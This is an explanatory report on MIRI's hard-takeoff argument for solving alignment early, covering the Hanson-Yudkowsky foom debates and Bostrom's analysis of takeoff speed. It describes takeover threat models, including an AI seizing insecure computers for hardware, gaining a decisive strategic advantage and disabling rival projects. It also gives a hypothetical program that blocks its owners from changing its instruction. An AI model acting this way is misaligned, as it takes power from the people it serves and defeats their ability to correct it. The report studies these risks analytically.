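# The hard-takeoff argument for solving AI alignment before the first powerful AI: MIRI's reasoning and the research it motivated

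## The argument in six steps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from AI systems more capable than people. For much of its history, its researchers held that the first AI able to improve its own design might very quickly become overwhelmingly powerful. If that is right, someone has to work out beforehand how to make such a system do what people intend, since nobody could repair it afterwards. This reasoning is the usual explanation for MIRI's research programme, which can look odd to outsiders. MIRI describes its research from 2013 to 2018 as foundational mathematical work relevant to AI. The papers that matter most here consist of definitions and theorems about idealised agents, and report no experiments on working AI systems.

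Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and writer, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such an AI the right goals would be a serious problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 about how fast AI could improve itself. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University who often worked with MIRI's researchers, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which analyses how quickly machines might overtake people and what might follow. Nate Soares joined MIRI in 2014, became its executive director a year later and has since become its president. Benja (also spelled Benya) Fallenstein, a MIRI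 researcher, wrote the institute's main technical statements of 2014 and 2015 with Soares.

The institute announced its present name on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and the institute had agreed to drop "Singularity" from its own name so that people would not confuse the two. *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, dates the change to 2014, which looks like a mistake. The institute kept its mission, so this report also uses "MIRI" for the earlier years.

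### Alignment and self-modification

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. MIRI's earlier word for it was "Friendliness".

Suppose a family hands its weekly grocery order to a program and tells it to keep the bill down. The family wants roughly the same meals for less money. A program that orders only rice is misaligned, because it follows the instruction as worded but not as the family meant it. An aligned program would look for cheaper ways to supply the usual meals. The family discovers the mistake on the first evening, when there is only rice to eat, and changes the instruction.

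If the program is also capable of self-modification, meaning it can rewrite its own code, it might start by improving the part that forecasts prices. But another part compares possible orders, and a rewrite that damages that part leaves a program that is better at shopping for the wrong thing. That version then writes the next one. MIRI's researchers call any agent built by another agent a "successor", including a modified version of the same agent. They worried about whether the original goal would be preserved through a long line of successors, most of them far more capable than the people who wrote the first instruction.

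In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three challenges, which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* quotes. The first is to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it. The second is to specify beneficial goals formally. In the grocery case, somebody has to write down what a good week's shopping is, and "a low bill" is not an adequate description. The third is to ensure that the agent cooperates with its programmers while they improve its design, because the initial version will certainly contain mistakes. A grocery program that blocked the family from changing its instruction because a change would raise the bill would fail the third challenge, even if it otherwise worked.

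### The steps

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI that can improve itself could pass from human-level to far superhuman ability very fast.
2. It could then gain power that nobody can take back.
3. So nobody could correct a failure of alignment in that AI.
4. Tests on weaker systems would not reveal enough about how the powerful one will behave.
5. So its makers need, before they run it, a rigorous account of why it will stay aligned as it changes itself.
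6. So researchers should start now on simplified mathematical models of self-modifying agents.

Step 1 rests on recursive self-improvement. Designing AI systems takes intelligence, so an AI better at it than its human designers could build a better AI, which could build a better one still. The self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence that would result is called an intelligence explosion. A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a fast intelligence explosion, in which ability climbs from roughly human to far superhuman in minutes to months and people have no time to respond. Haggstrom (2013), a mathematician writing about Yudkowsky's scenario, gave the time as perhaps weeks or even hours. MIRI's own writers did not always specify a speed. In the abstract that MIRI's *New report* reproduces, Fallenstein and Soares wrote only that artificial agents may far surpass human intelligence once they can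 improve themselves further.

A very able system is not yet a powerful one, and step 2 supplies the link. In Haggstrom's telling the loop ends with an AI smart enough to take over the world. Bostrom's term for such a position is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. If an AI with goals its makers did not intend holds that position, the makers cannot switch it off or retrain it, and they cannot start again with a better design. This is step 3. It makes the first operation of an AI that could disempower humanity a critical try, one where failure rules out another attempt. Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), put the thought in a sentence: "Humanity only gets one shot at getting machine superintelligence right." (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

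Step 4 concerns rehearsing for the single attempt. Any test that humanity is sure to survive is a test of an AI that cannot overpower humanity, and the makers then have to apply its results to an AI that can. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may be the same person, but can work out when stealing would pay. The step is deliberately worded with "enough" rather than "anything". In the same essay, Yudkowsky complains that people hear his warning as advice to learn nothing from earlier AIs, and he rejects that reading.

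Step 5 is that the makers would need more than test results. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that an implementation which "merely seems" to meet their three challenges will not suffice, and that its makers must also gain "a solid theoretical understanding of why that confidence is justified". We can call this near-proof assurance, meaning confidence in a system's behaviour that rests on a rigorous account of why it works, with formal proof as the model. Self-modification makes this more demanding, because the account must also cover future versions that the AI itself will design. Yudkowsky explained why in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post introducing a draft paper, where he wrote that each self-modification should not add a significant, independent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, an AI that rewrites itself many times would run that risk each time.

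Nobody could write such an account for a real AI in 2013, and step 6 is a proposal about where to begin. Yudkowsky compared the problem to chess. Describing a machine that would play perfect chess given infinite computing power is far from building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who cannot describe even the ideal machine is confused about what playing chess involves and has little hope of building a real one. He added that nobody could be certain the same relation holds between his simplified agents and a real self-modifying AI, but that every line of investigation has to start somewhere. Fallenstein and Soares were similarly cautious about their own models. They studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, and called this the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, but thought it unlikely that real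 agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

MIRI's 2014 research agenda was broader than step 6 alone would require. Its six supporting papers covered corrigibility (whether an AI lets its makers correct it), idealised decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts, reasoning about self-improving agents, realistic models of the world, and learning human values. Only one of them is mainly about an agent's trust in its successors.

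### Where the argument comes from

The six steps are a reconstruction. Their parts lie scattered over blog posts, a debate, a philosopher's book and a series of technical reports, by several people writing for different readers. These are the main dates:

- 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute.
- November–December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. They argued the matter again in person in 2011, and MIRI collected the exchanges in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which runs to 730 pages.
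- 11–18 November 2012: four people met for what MIRI later called its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. They were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. According to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), they worked on how a system can reason in probabilities about its own reasoning.
- October 2013: Yudkowsky and Herreshoff issued the paper on tiling agents, which are agents whose decision rule approves building successors with the same rule and goals, without limit. An earlier draft was online by June.
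- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.
- December 2014: Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In 2016 MIRI gave it a new title beginning *Agent Foundations*, to tell it apart from a second agenda on machine learning, and "agent foundations" became the name for this whole line of mathematical work.
- January 2015: Fallenstein and Soares released their report on Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about an agent, typically a smarter successor, whose particular actions one cannot predict.

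Yudkowsky does not accept every version of this argument. Collier considers a fast takeoff essential to the rest of the case. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on it, but he did not persuade her. Yudkowsky also disputes a common reading of steps 5 and 6, that MIRI hoped to prove mathematically that an AI was safe. In the 2026 essay, he writes that mathematics cannot do this even in principle, and that MIRI knew this from the start.

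## Recursive self-improvement in the 2008 debate

In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote the best-known early statement of the intelligence explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the intellectual abilities of any human. He argued that because it could take over the design of better machines, it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

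Parts of the idea predate Good's 1965 statement. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control, and Good's 1959 description of machines that design better machines. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the article that contains the 1965 statement, nevertheless begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Under his condition, the machine itself is supposed to supply the method of control, whereas MIRI's programme starts from the view that people need the method before they switch the machine on.

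Good's argument leaves open how fast the improvement would be and whether it would stay inside one machine. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about both in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a jump within a single AI, over weeks or hours, that would leave it far smarter than anything else. Most of his critics doubted the speed, but Yudkowsky noted during the debate that Hanson mainly doubted that the jump would be local, meaning confined to one project.

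### Why feedback might change the curve

Yudkowsky's basic concept was optimization power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If someone shuffles the parts of a car at random, the result will almost certainly not be a vehicle of any kind. A process that reliably produces working cars therefore does a great deal of optimization. Human designers optimize, and so does natural selection, although it has no foresight and needs many generations for each change.

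In both cases the optimizer stays nearly the same while its products accumulate. Natural selection has produced cats and dinosaurs, neither of which redesigned it. People invented writing and science with much the same brains as the first farmers. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would break this pattern. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI itself uses such an algorithm. If it succeeds, it can install the new version and be more capable when it starts the next task.

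Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) distinguishes three sources of sudden jumps that could occur in history even without this kind of feedback. In a cascade, one development opens the way to a different one. Farming led to trade and debt records, which led to writing, and farming surpluses let some people specialise. A cycle is more regular, because the output of a process becomes the input for its next round. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Insights can cascade, but they don't cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful.

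His example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th layer in place and the control rods far enough out, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died away, so a tiny change in the reactor made a very large difference to its behaviour.

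Yudkowsky acknowledged that the comparison was inexact, because uranium atoms split the same way every time, whereas a programmer has to find a new improvement each time. One reader objected that Hanson did not need to deny that cycles can cause jumps, and that Fermi had a theory precise enough to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. The objection seems fair. The reactor shows that such a threshold is possible, but we would need an estimate of an AI's k to know whether the AI is near one.

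The mathematical version of the argument uses compound interest. If an investor spends the interest on a bond every year, total receipts grow in a straight line:

y = m·t

Here y is the total so far, t is time and m is a constant. If the investor puts the interest into more bonds, the rate of growth depends on the total:

dy/dt = m·y

The solution is exponential, y = e^(m·t) for a starting value of 1. Feeding the output back in changes the shape of the curve, and Yudkowsky gave this as his reason for not extending past trends into a future with self-improving AI. He did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations.

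The feedback also has to be strong and repeated. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky considered the objection that computer chips already improve themselves, since engineers design chips on computers. Chip performance doubled every eighteen months, and he guessed that this would change to perhaps nineteen months if Intel's engineers used ten-year-old computers, or seventeen if they used computers from ten years in the future. (A commenter replied that modern chips were too complex to simulate on old hardware.) He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling takes eighteen months, but the engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months of outside time and the one after that takes four and a half. This gives the equation dy/dt = e^y, where y is the time the engineers have experienced, and its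 solution goes to infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and said physical limits would stop it, but he used it to show how different running on a computer is from using one.

### Flatline or foom

Feedback does not guarantee continued growth. Yudkowsky gave the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, and it uses the extra speed to find further savings at the same rate (k = 0.2), the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. He was more interested in EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb, including some for revising its own rules, and became champion at a war game without having played a human before. It improved some of its rules, which led to a few more improvements, and then it stopped making progress.

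He concluded from this that a system feeding its improvements back into itself should either stall or explode. A gradual takeoff at a pace that suits people would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole.

The equations alone do not establish this. Suppose ability grows at the rate dy/dt = y^p, where p describes how well ability turns into further improvement. At p = 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 it reaches infinity in finite time. But at p = 1/2, ability grows roughly as the square of time, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. Even exponential growth can be fast or slow, doubling every hour or every decade. One reader of the posts asked how anyone could call a slow takeoff unlikely if no mathematics can predict a takeoff's path. Yudkowsky answered that we can estimate how small a target is without knowing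 where an asteroid will go. He argued that the speeds people can manage are a small part of the possible range, so a takeoff would probably fall outside them.

That reply has some force, but it treats the AI's speed as unrelated to ours. The same reader pointed out that people would be making the improvements for years beforehand, and that even a very able AI would depend for a time on a human economy to make its parts. *Why AI may not foom* (2013), a critique, also questions the stall, arguing that a mind with no immediate insight into a problem can fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search, so it need not stop entirely.

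Yudkowsky also appealed to evolution. Selection pressure on brains had been roughly constant, and progress from early hominids to modern humans had not slowed down. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. So he argued that the search for better brains had shown no visible sign of diminishing returns up to the human level. He conceded that this evidence comes from a single lineage. It also comes from a search process very unlike an engineer's, and we are looking back from the one lineage in which the search succeeded.

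He also expected a jump because an AI could acquire more hardware. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. If it took over poorly secured computers on the Internet, or rented more, it might have 10,000 times the computing power. Even if that made it improve only ten times faster, the changes would take five years, without counting any further speedup from the changes themselves.

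### Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling, summarizes Hanson's view that technologies build on each other over decades or centuries, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Hanson accepted that tools help make better tools, but in the debate with Yudkowsky he wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

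Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that seeks investment for a plan to quickly improve its tools by using them on each other, keep the results to itself, and emerge able to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought a few key insights had not been enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

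Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback was too weak. He generously supposed that a computer made its user 10% better at the relevant work, but people still had to do nearly everything else. The feedback would have been much stronger if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson was surprised that Engelbart failed to take over the world, but they disagreed about whether an AI that can change how it thinks is enough like a team with better tools for Engelbart's failure to be much evidence about AI.

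In 2010, Hanson developed the point about small insights by comparing minds to cities. He roughly estimated that land and buildings around New York made up over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002. That value comes mainly from how the city is organised, which nobody understands deeply. In principle, a brilliant theory of cities could let its discoverers build a city that outcompetes all the others. He wrote that we do not worry about this because cities work well by getting a great many details right. He expected the same of minds, whose parts depend on each other in complicated ways.

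Hanson was therefore more patient than Yudkowsky with Cyc, Lenat's later project to build an AI by giving it individual pieces of everyday knowledge. He suggested that answering encyclopedia questions might be the right weak ability to start from, but that nobody knew. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless. He pointed out that chimpanzees have brains with much the same overall structure as ours, but nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France. He concluded that knowledge does little without the right mental algorithms beneath it, and thought Cyc was much further from having them than a chimpanzee is. The example is good evidence that the design of a mind matters a great deal, but it does not show whether researchers would find the missing design in one piece or in a thousand.

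The next disagreement was about whether a leading project could stay ahead. Hanson listed conditions that create a large gap between the best competitor and the rest, and others that limit it. The gap is limited when information leaks let rivals copy the leader, when shared standards make the copied information easier to use, and when firms buy inputs from each other, so that a winner's gains also go to its suppliers. He thought the transitions to farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier ones mainly because information leaked more easily, which he took as a good sign for the future.

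Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. He included how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. He also included shared values, since Engelbart had every reason to show the mouse to fellow scientists, while AI projects with conflicting goals would have less reason to cooperate. He argued that an AI that had seized spare computing power could defend it against other AIs. Finally, an AI's improvements to its own algorithms could not spread through human brains, since nobody can yet rewrite a brain. This last argument explains why people would fall behind, but not why a second AI project with similar machines and some stolen notes would fall equally far behind, which was the possibility Hanson had in mind.

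Hanson also doubted the step from intelligence to physical power. In the scenario, a week-old machine whose only visible act has been to order a few proteins by mail knows how to turn them into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Hanson remarked on how much intelligence this would require. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in living cells, are already fairly general molecular factories and can replicate themselves.

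Hanson did not rule out very rapid growth, and he was most interested in whole-brain emulation as a route to it. This would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software, which would not require a theory of intelligence because the software would copy whatever the brain does. Once it worked, people could make more workers by making more computers, and the economy could grow much faster than it does today. Many firms and emulated people could share in that growth, although a guest contributor, Carl Shulman, examined whether emulation might also lead to a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky thought this route left out the most important part. He argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that making minds faster or more numerous does not make them smarter, and that somebody would soon try to modify the emulations to make them more intelligent. The modified emulations could then modify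 themselves.

A dispute about method underlay these disagreements. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own abstractions, such as optimization power and recursion, which nobody had tested on cases where we can check the answer, whereas economists' ideas about growth and innovation had at least been tested against a lot of data. When Yudkowsky defended his use of "recursion", Hanson replied that his model left out features of even the simplest standard growth models. He also noted that some loops of mutually helpful factors do not speed up growth at all.

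Yudkowsky argued in his defence that a trend is a poor guide once its causes change. He compared relying on one to predicting how a bird will fly above the atmosphere from how it flies within it. If an abstraction is too coarse to describe the new feedback, we cannot use it to conclude that the feedback will make no difference. He also thought that a handful of past growth transitions could be extrapolated in too many ways. Both objections seem justified. Hanson's evidence is better tested, but none of it comes from a mind that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky's concepts address that case directly, but there is almost nothing to check them against.

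### The 2011 debate and the 2013 report

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's overview, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The motion was narrower than their blog debate. It was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Because the motion focused on concentration of control, Hanson could accept very fast change and still oppose it.

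Hanson wrote after the event that the main issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general design of minds are. If there are a few huge ones, a team that finds the first might build an AI that finds the rest before anyone else can, whereas no team gets far ahead if there are very many small ones. This is perhaps the clearest statement of what the two disagree about.

Yudkowsky took up the speed question again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 technical report reprinted at the end of Hanson and Yudkowsky. Its central concept is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI, or a well-coordinated group of AIs, spends mental effort on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These give it more mental effort to spend. Whether the process fades or accelerates depends on how much new ability each round buys. (Bostrom would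 soon express the resulting speed as an equation.)

The evidence he reviewed is mixed. Large brains use a lot of energy, so selection favours a larger one only while the extra ability helps reproduction enough to outweigh the energy used. Hominid brains kept growing for millions of years, which suggests that the returns did not fall sharply. But if early humans were competing mainly with each other, being slightly cleverer than the neighbours could have helped them leave many more descendants even when it solved few new problems.

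Chess gave less support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Programs had typically needed exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in rating, while people seemed to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they spent studying. Yudkowsky had already discussed this difference in 2008, and explained it by saying that programs searched through raw moves while strong players understood patterns in the game. On that explanation, the returns on more computing or study depend on the kind of mind, and an AI's returns might fall anywhere between those of chess programs and those of people.

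The history of hardware is similarly hard to interpret. Chips improved exponentially for decades while the engineers' brains ran at the same speed, so we might expect much faster progress if the engineers sped up too. But the industry also spent far more on research and factories over time, which could suggest diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curves for the return on investment and say which of them history had already ruled out. He did not offer a formal model that would settle the matter, so he left the shape of the curve, on which the first step of the hard-takeoff argument depends, as an open research question.

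In a written discussion with Yudkowsky in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he thought recursive self-improvement was a powerful abstraction that Yudkowsky had trusted too far. AI had advanced a long way because people trained larger neural networks with more data and computing power, and no system had needed to rewrite itself first. Yudkowsky answered, in essence, that self-improvement had been the clearest example of his broader claim that gains in ability need not keep to a human pace, and that big gains without self-improvement did not reassure him.

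The 2008 posts partly support Yudkowsky. In the exchange with Hanson, he called self-improvement the sharpest break with the past but "nowhere near being the only such factor", and he cited the rise of human intelligence as a jump that had happened without it. But the claim that an AI must either stall or explode depends on feedback, and it barely covers the years of rapid but observable progress that Ngo was describing. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so researchers can try to measure the feedback.

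### What each picture implies for safety work

If Yudkowsky was right about both speed and locality, one project, perhaps a small one, would cross the threshold, and within weeks its AI would be beyond anyone's control. That would leave no time for other projects to study what went wrong or for governments to make rules. Even the project's own staff might not know they were near the threshold, since the system could look unimpressive until its improvements started to compound. They would have to rely on what they already knew about alignment. It would therefore make sense to start years ahead, on problems that do not depend on knowing who will build the system or how.

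In Hanson's view, the first very capable AI is one product among many. Its makers buy parts from other firms, lose some of their secrets to competitors and sell to customers who can go elsewhere. A badly aligned system may do serious harm, but other systems of similar strength exist alongside it, and its makers can learn from the failure before building the next one. Much of the useful safety work can then wait until there are real systems to examine. Hanson suggested that people who feared a single dominant winner should promote whatever narrows the gap between competitors, including shared standards and firms owning stakes in each other.

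Alignment would still be necessary if growth were gradual and distributed. Firms that copy each other's designs can copy the same flaw, and if the whole economy sped up, as Hanson thought emulation might cause it to, there could be little time to correct anything even with no single project in the lead. But the first powerful AI would have no special importance in his picture, which removes the strongest reason to solve the whole problem before anyone builds one.

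## Takeoff speed and decisive advantage in Bostrom's Superintelligence

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about how fast an AI would improve and whether one project would keep the gains. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers the first question in chapter 4 and the second in chapter 5. Bostrom treats both as separate from the question of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone could expect human-level AI to be a century away and still think it would become superintelligent over a weekend.

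### How long a takeoff lasts

In Bostrom's scheme, a takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches one ordinary adult who has access to the information and technology of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly above the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. He fixed both human standards at their 2014 level so that the endpoint would not change if people became more capable.

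Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes, hours or days. The hard takeoff in MIRI's argument lasts minutes to months, so it includes his fast takeoffs and the quickest of his moderate ones.

Bostrom chose these ranges based on what people could do in the time available. During a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, universities could train new experts, and researchers could try one approach after another. He expected most early preparations to become obsolete in this case as better solutions emerged. A moderate takeoff would leave time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, people might not notice anything unusual until they had already lost, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.

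Bostrom admitted that history contains no example of a fast or moderate takeoff. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still thought a slow takeoff unlikely, and organised his reasons around one equation.

### The equation and the crossover

Bostrom wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

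Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so the higher it is, the less a given amount of effort achieves. Bostrom called the equation qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. He also noted that recalcitrance could be calculated from the effort and the resulting improvement. This makes the equation close to a definition, and the substantive claims are about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system gets smarter.

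Let I be intelligence, O optimization power, R recalcitrance and t time, all in arbitrary units, with I = 1 at the start. Then dI/dt = O/R. Four simple cases show the kinds of growth this equation allows.

- Effort and recalcitrance both stay at 1. Then dI/dt = 1 and I = 1 + t, a straight line. This is roughly a team of fixed size making steady progress.
- The AI supplies all the effort, so O = I, and recalcitrance stays at 1. Then dI/dt = I and I = e^t, which is exponential growth.
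- The AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then dI/dt = I² and I = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1.
- The AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance rises as I. Then dI/dt = 1 and I = 1 + t, the same straight line as in the first case.

In the last case, the AI puts all its gains into improving itself but does no better than the fixed team, because each gain makes the next one harder to find by the same factor that it makes the AI better at finding it. All four cases start at the same level and speed, so a single measurement of progress at the start could not distinguish them. More generally, if recalcitrance grows as I^a, the equation becomes dI/dt = I^(1 − a). In the 2008 argument, whether progress stalled or exploded depended on which curve in this same family applied, and someone would have to find the value of a to know that.

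Bostrom divided optimization power, the effort applied to improving an AI, into contributions from the AI itself, the project developing it and the rest of the world. The AI would not supply all of this effort at first. The crossover is the point after which it contributes more than the other two sources combined. From then on, any gain in the AI's ability adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

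*Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post by the researcher Katja Grace for a reading group on the book, uses Google to illustrate how far off a crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement would come only very slightly sooner. Google would be near the crossover if its products did most of what its employees needed to work, so that a 10% improvement in the products made the employees almost 10% more productive. Grace found this hard to imagine, even for Google.

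Bostrom gave a numerical example of what could follow a crossover. Before it, people supply a constant effort c, and the system doubles in ability every 18 months, about the historical rate for Moore's law combined with better software. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance is falling as 1/I. If recalcitrance goes on falling in this way after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, ability has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and the curve reaches infinity at 18. (He added that physical limits would intervene.)

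The result depends heavily on that condition. The first row below is Bostrom's case. The other two use his figures, including the outside effort and the speed of improvement at crossover, and change only recalcitrance after that point.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Equation | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling as 1/I | dI/dt = (c + I)·I | 7.5 months | 17.9 months |
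| Stays at its crossover level | dI/dt = (c + I)·c | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = (c + I)·c²/I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

At the first doubling, the three cases are only a few months apart. By the time ability has grown a thousandfold, one is a moderate takeoff and another has lasted centuries. Bostrom presented his own curve as an illustration, not as the likely one. He claimed only that feedback after the crossover tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been. That is true in all three rows, so it can't be used to determine which row describes our situation.

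### Reasons to expect low recalcitrance

No human-level AI existed in 2014, so Bostrom argued about its recalcitrance from what such a system might be like. Making people smarter is hard, because better diet and schooling already bring diminishing returns. Organisations are not much easier to improve, and he guessed that the vast effort people put into improving them raises humanity's total capacity by a couple of percent a year at most. But he saw several reasons why software near human level could be easier to improve.

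A project might lack only one key insight, and finding it could take the AI from well below human level to well above. Or an AI might have both special-purpose tricks and a general ability to reason, and use whichever gives the better answer. As long as the general reasoning is worse, programmers can improve it without changing the results. Once it overtakes the tricks, the whole system suddenly starts getting better. In the reading group's discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one participant objected that the second example shows how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but gives no reason to think it is low. The same participant thought a last missing insight was conceivable, but rare on a large scale and no more likely for AI than for other projects.

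An AI could also gain from existing knowledge and computing power. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at enormous speed. It might be about as capable as an adult overall, and it could read the whole Library of Congress within a few weeks. If the first human-level program ran on a single PC, its owners could spend a million dollars to run it on thousands of times as much hardware. Bostrom called such unused resources an overhang.

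Another participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that reads so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This objection has held up well, because companies train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, and the models take in much of what people have written long before they can do most human work. The companies also use very expensive computers, and Bostrom had said that a project already doing so could not cheaply buy a thousand times more computing power. Part of the hardware argument still holds, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

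A fast takeoff does not require low recalcitrance if effort rises fast enough, and Bostrom thought it would. A system that reached human level would attract money and researchers, and after the crossover it would add its own growing effort. Grace looked for evidence on the effect of outside funding in renewable energy, where governments sharply increased their spending around 1980. She found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which were nearly straight lines. A reader offered gene sequencing as a counterexample, since its costs fell quickly after the Human Genome Project brought in money. Two technologies are too few to settle how AI would respond, but they show that more money can have very different effects.

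Bostrom wrote that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, but that he could not rule out a slow one because the shape of the recalcitrance curve was "not yet well characterized". This conclusion was more cautious than his reputation as a believer in fast takeoff might suggest.

### From a fast takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage

In chapter 5, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would be able to take control of the world. His answer depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the gap between the leader and the next project. He estimated typical gaps from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles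 carrying several separately aimed warheads.

If AI projects are a few months to a few years apart, a fast takeoff would almost certainly be over before the second project's had begun. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably develop side by side. A moderate takeoff could go either way. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and a rival starts six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, while the rival reaches its crossover only in month 15. Although their takeoffs overlap, the leader becomes superintelligent while the rival still depends mainly on human engineers. The leader could then disable its competitors and make its position permanent. Bostrom called this a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be anything from a democracy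 to one dominant AI.

Hanson had expected leaks and copying to keep competitors close together. Bostrom accepted that imitation helps followers, but argued that a laboratory that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it would need to copy. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, since its parts need not have interests of their own and no rival could hire them away.

In *Superintelligence 7*, the group's post on this chapter, Grace (2014) pointed out that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A lead would therefore have to grow mainly after the crossover. It does in Bostrom's example, but the example's three-month path to superintelligence also assumes that recalcitrance stays low.

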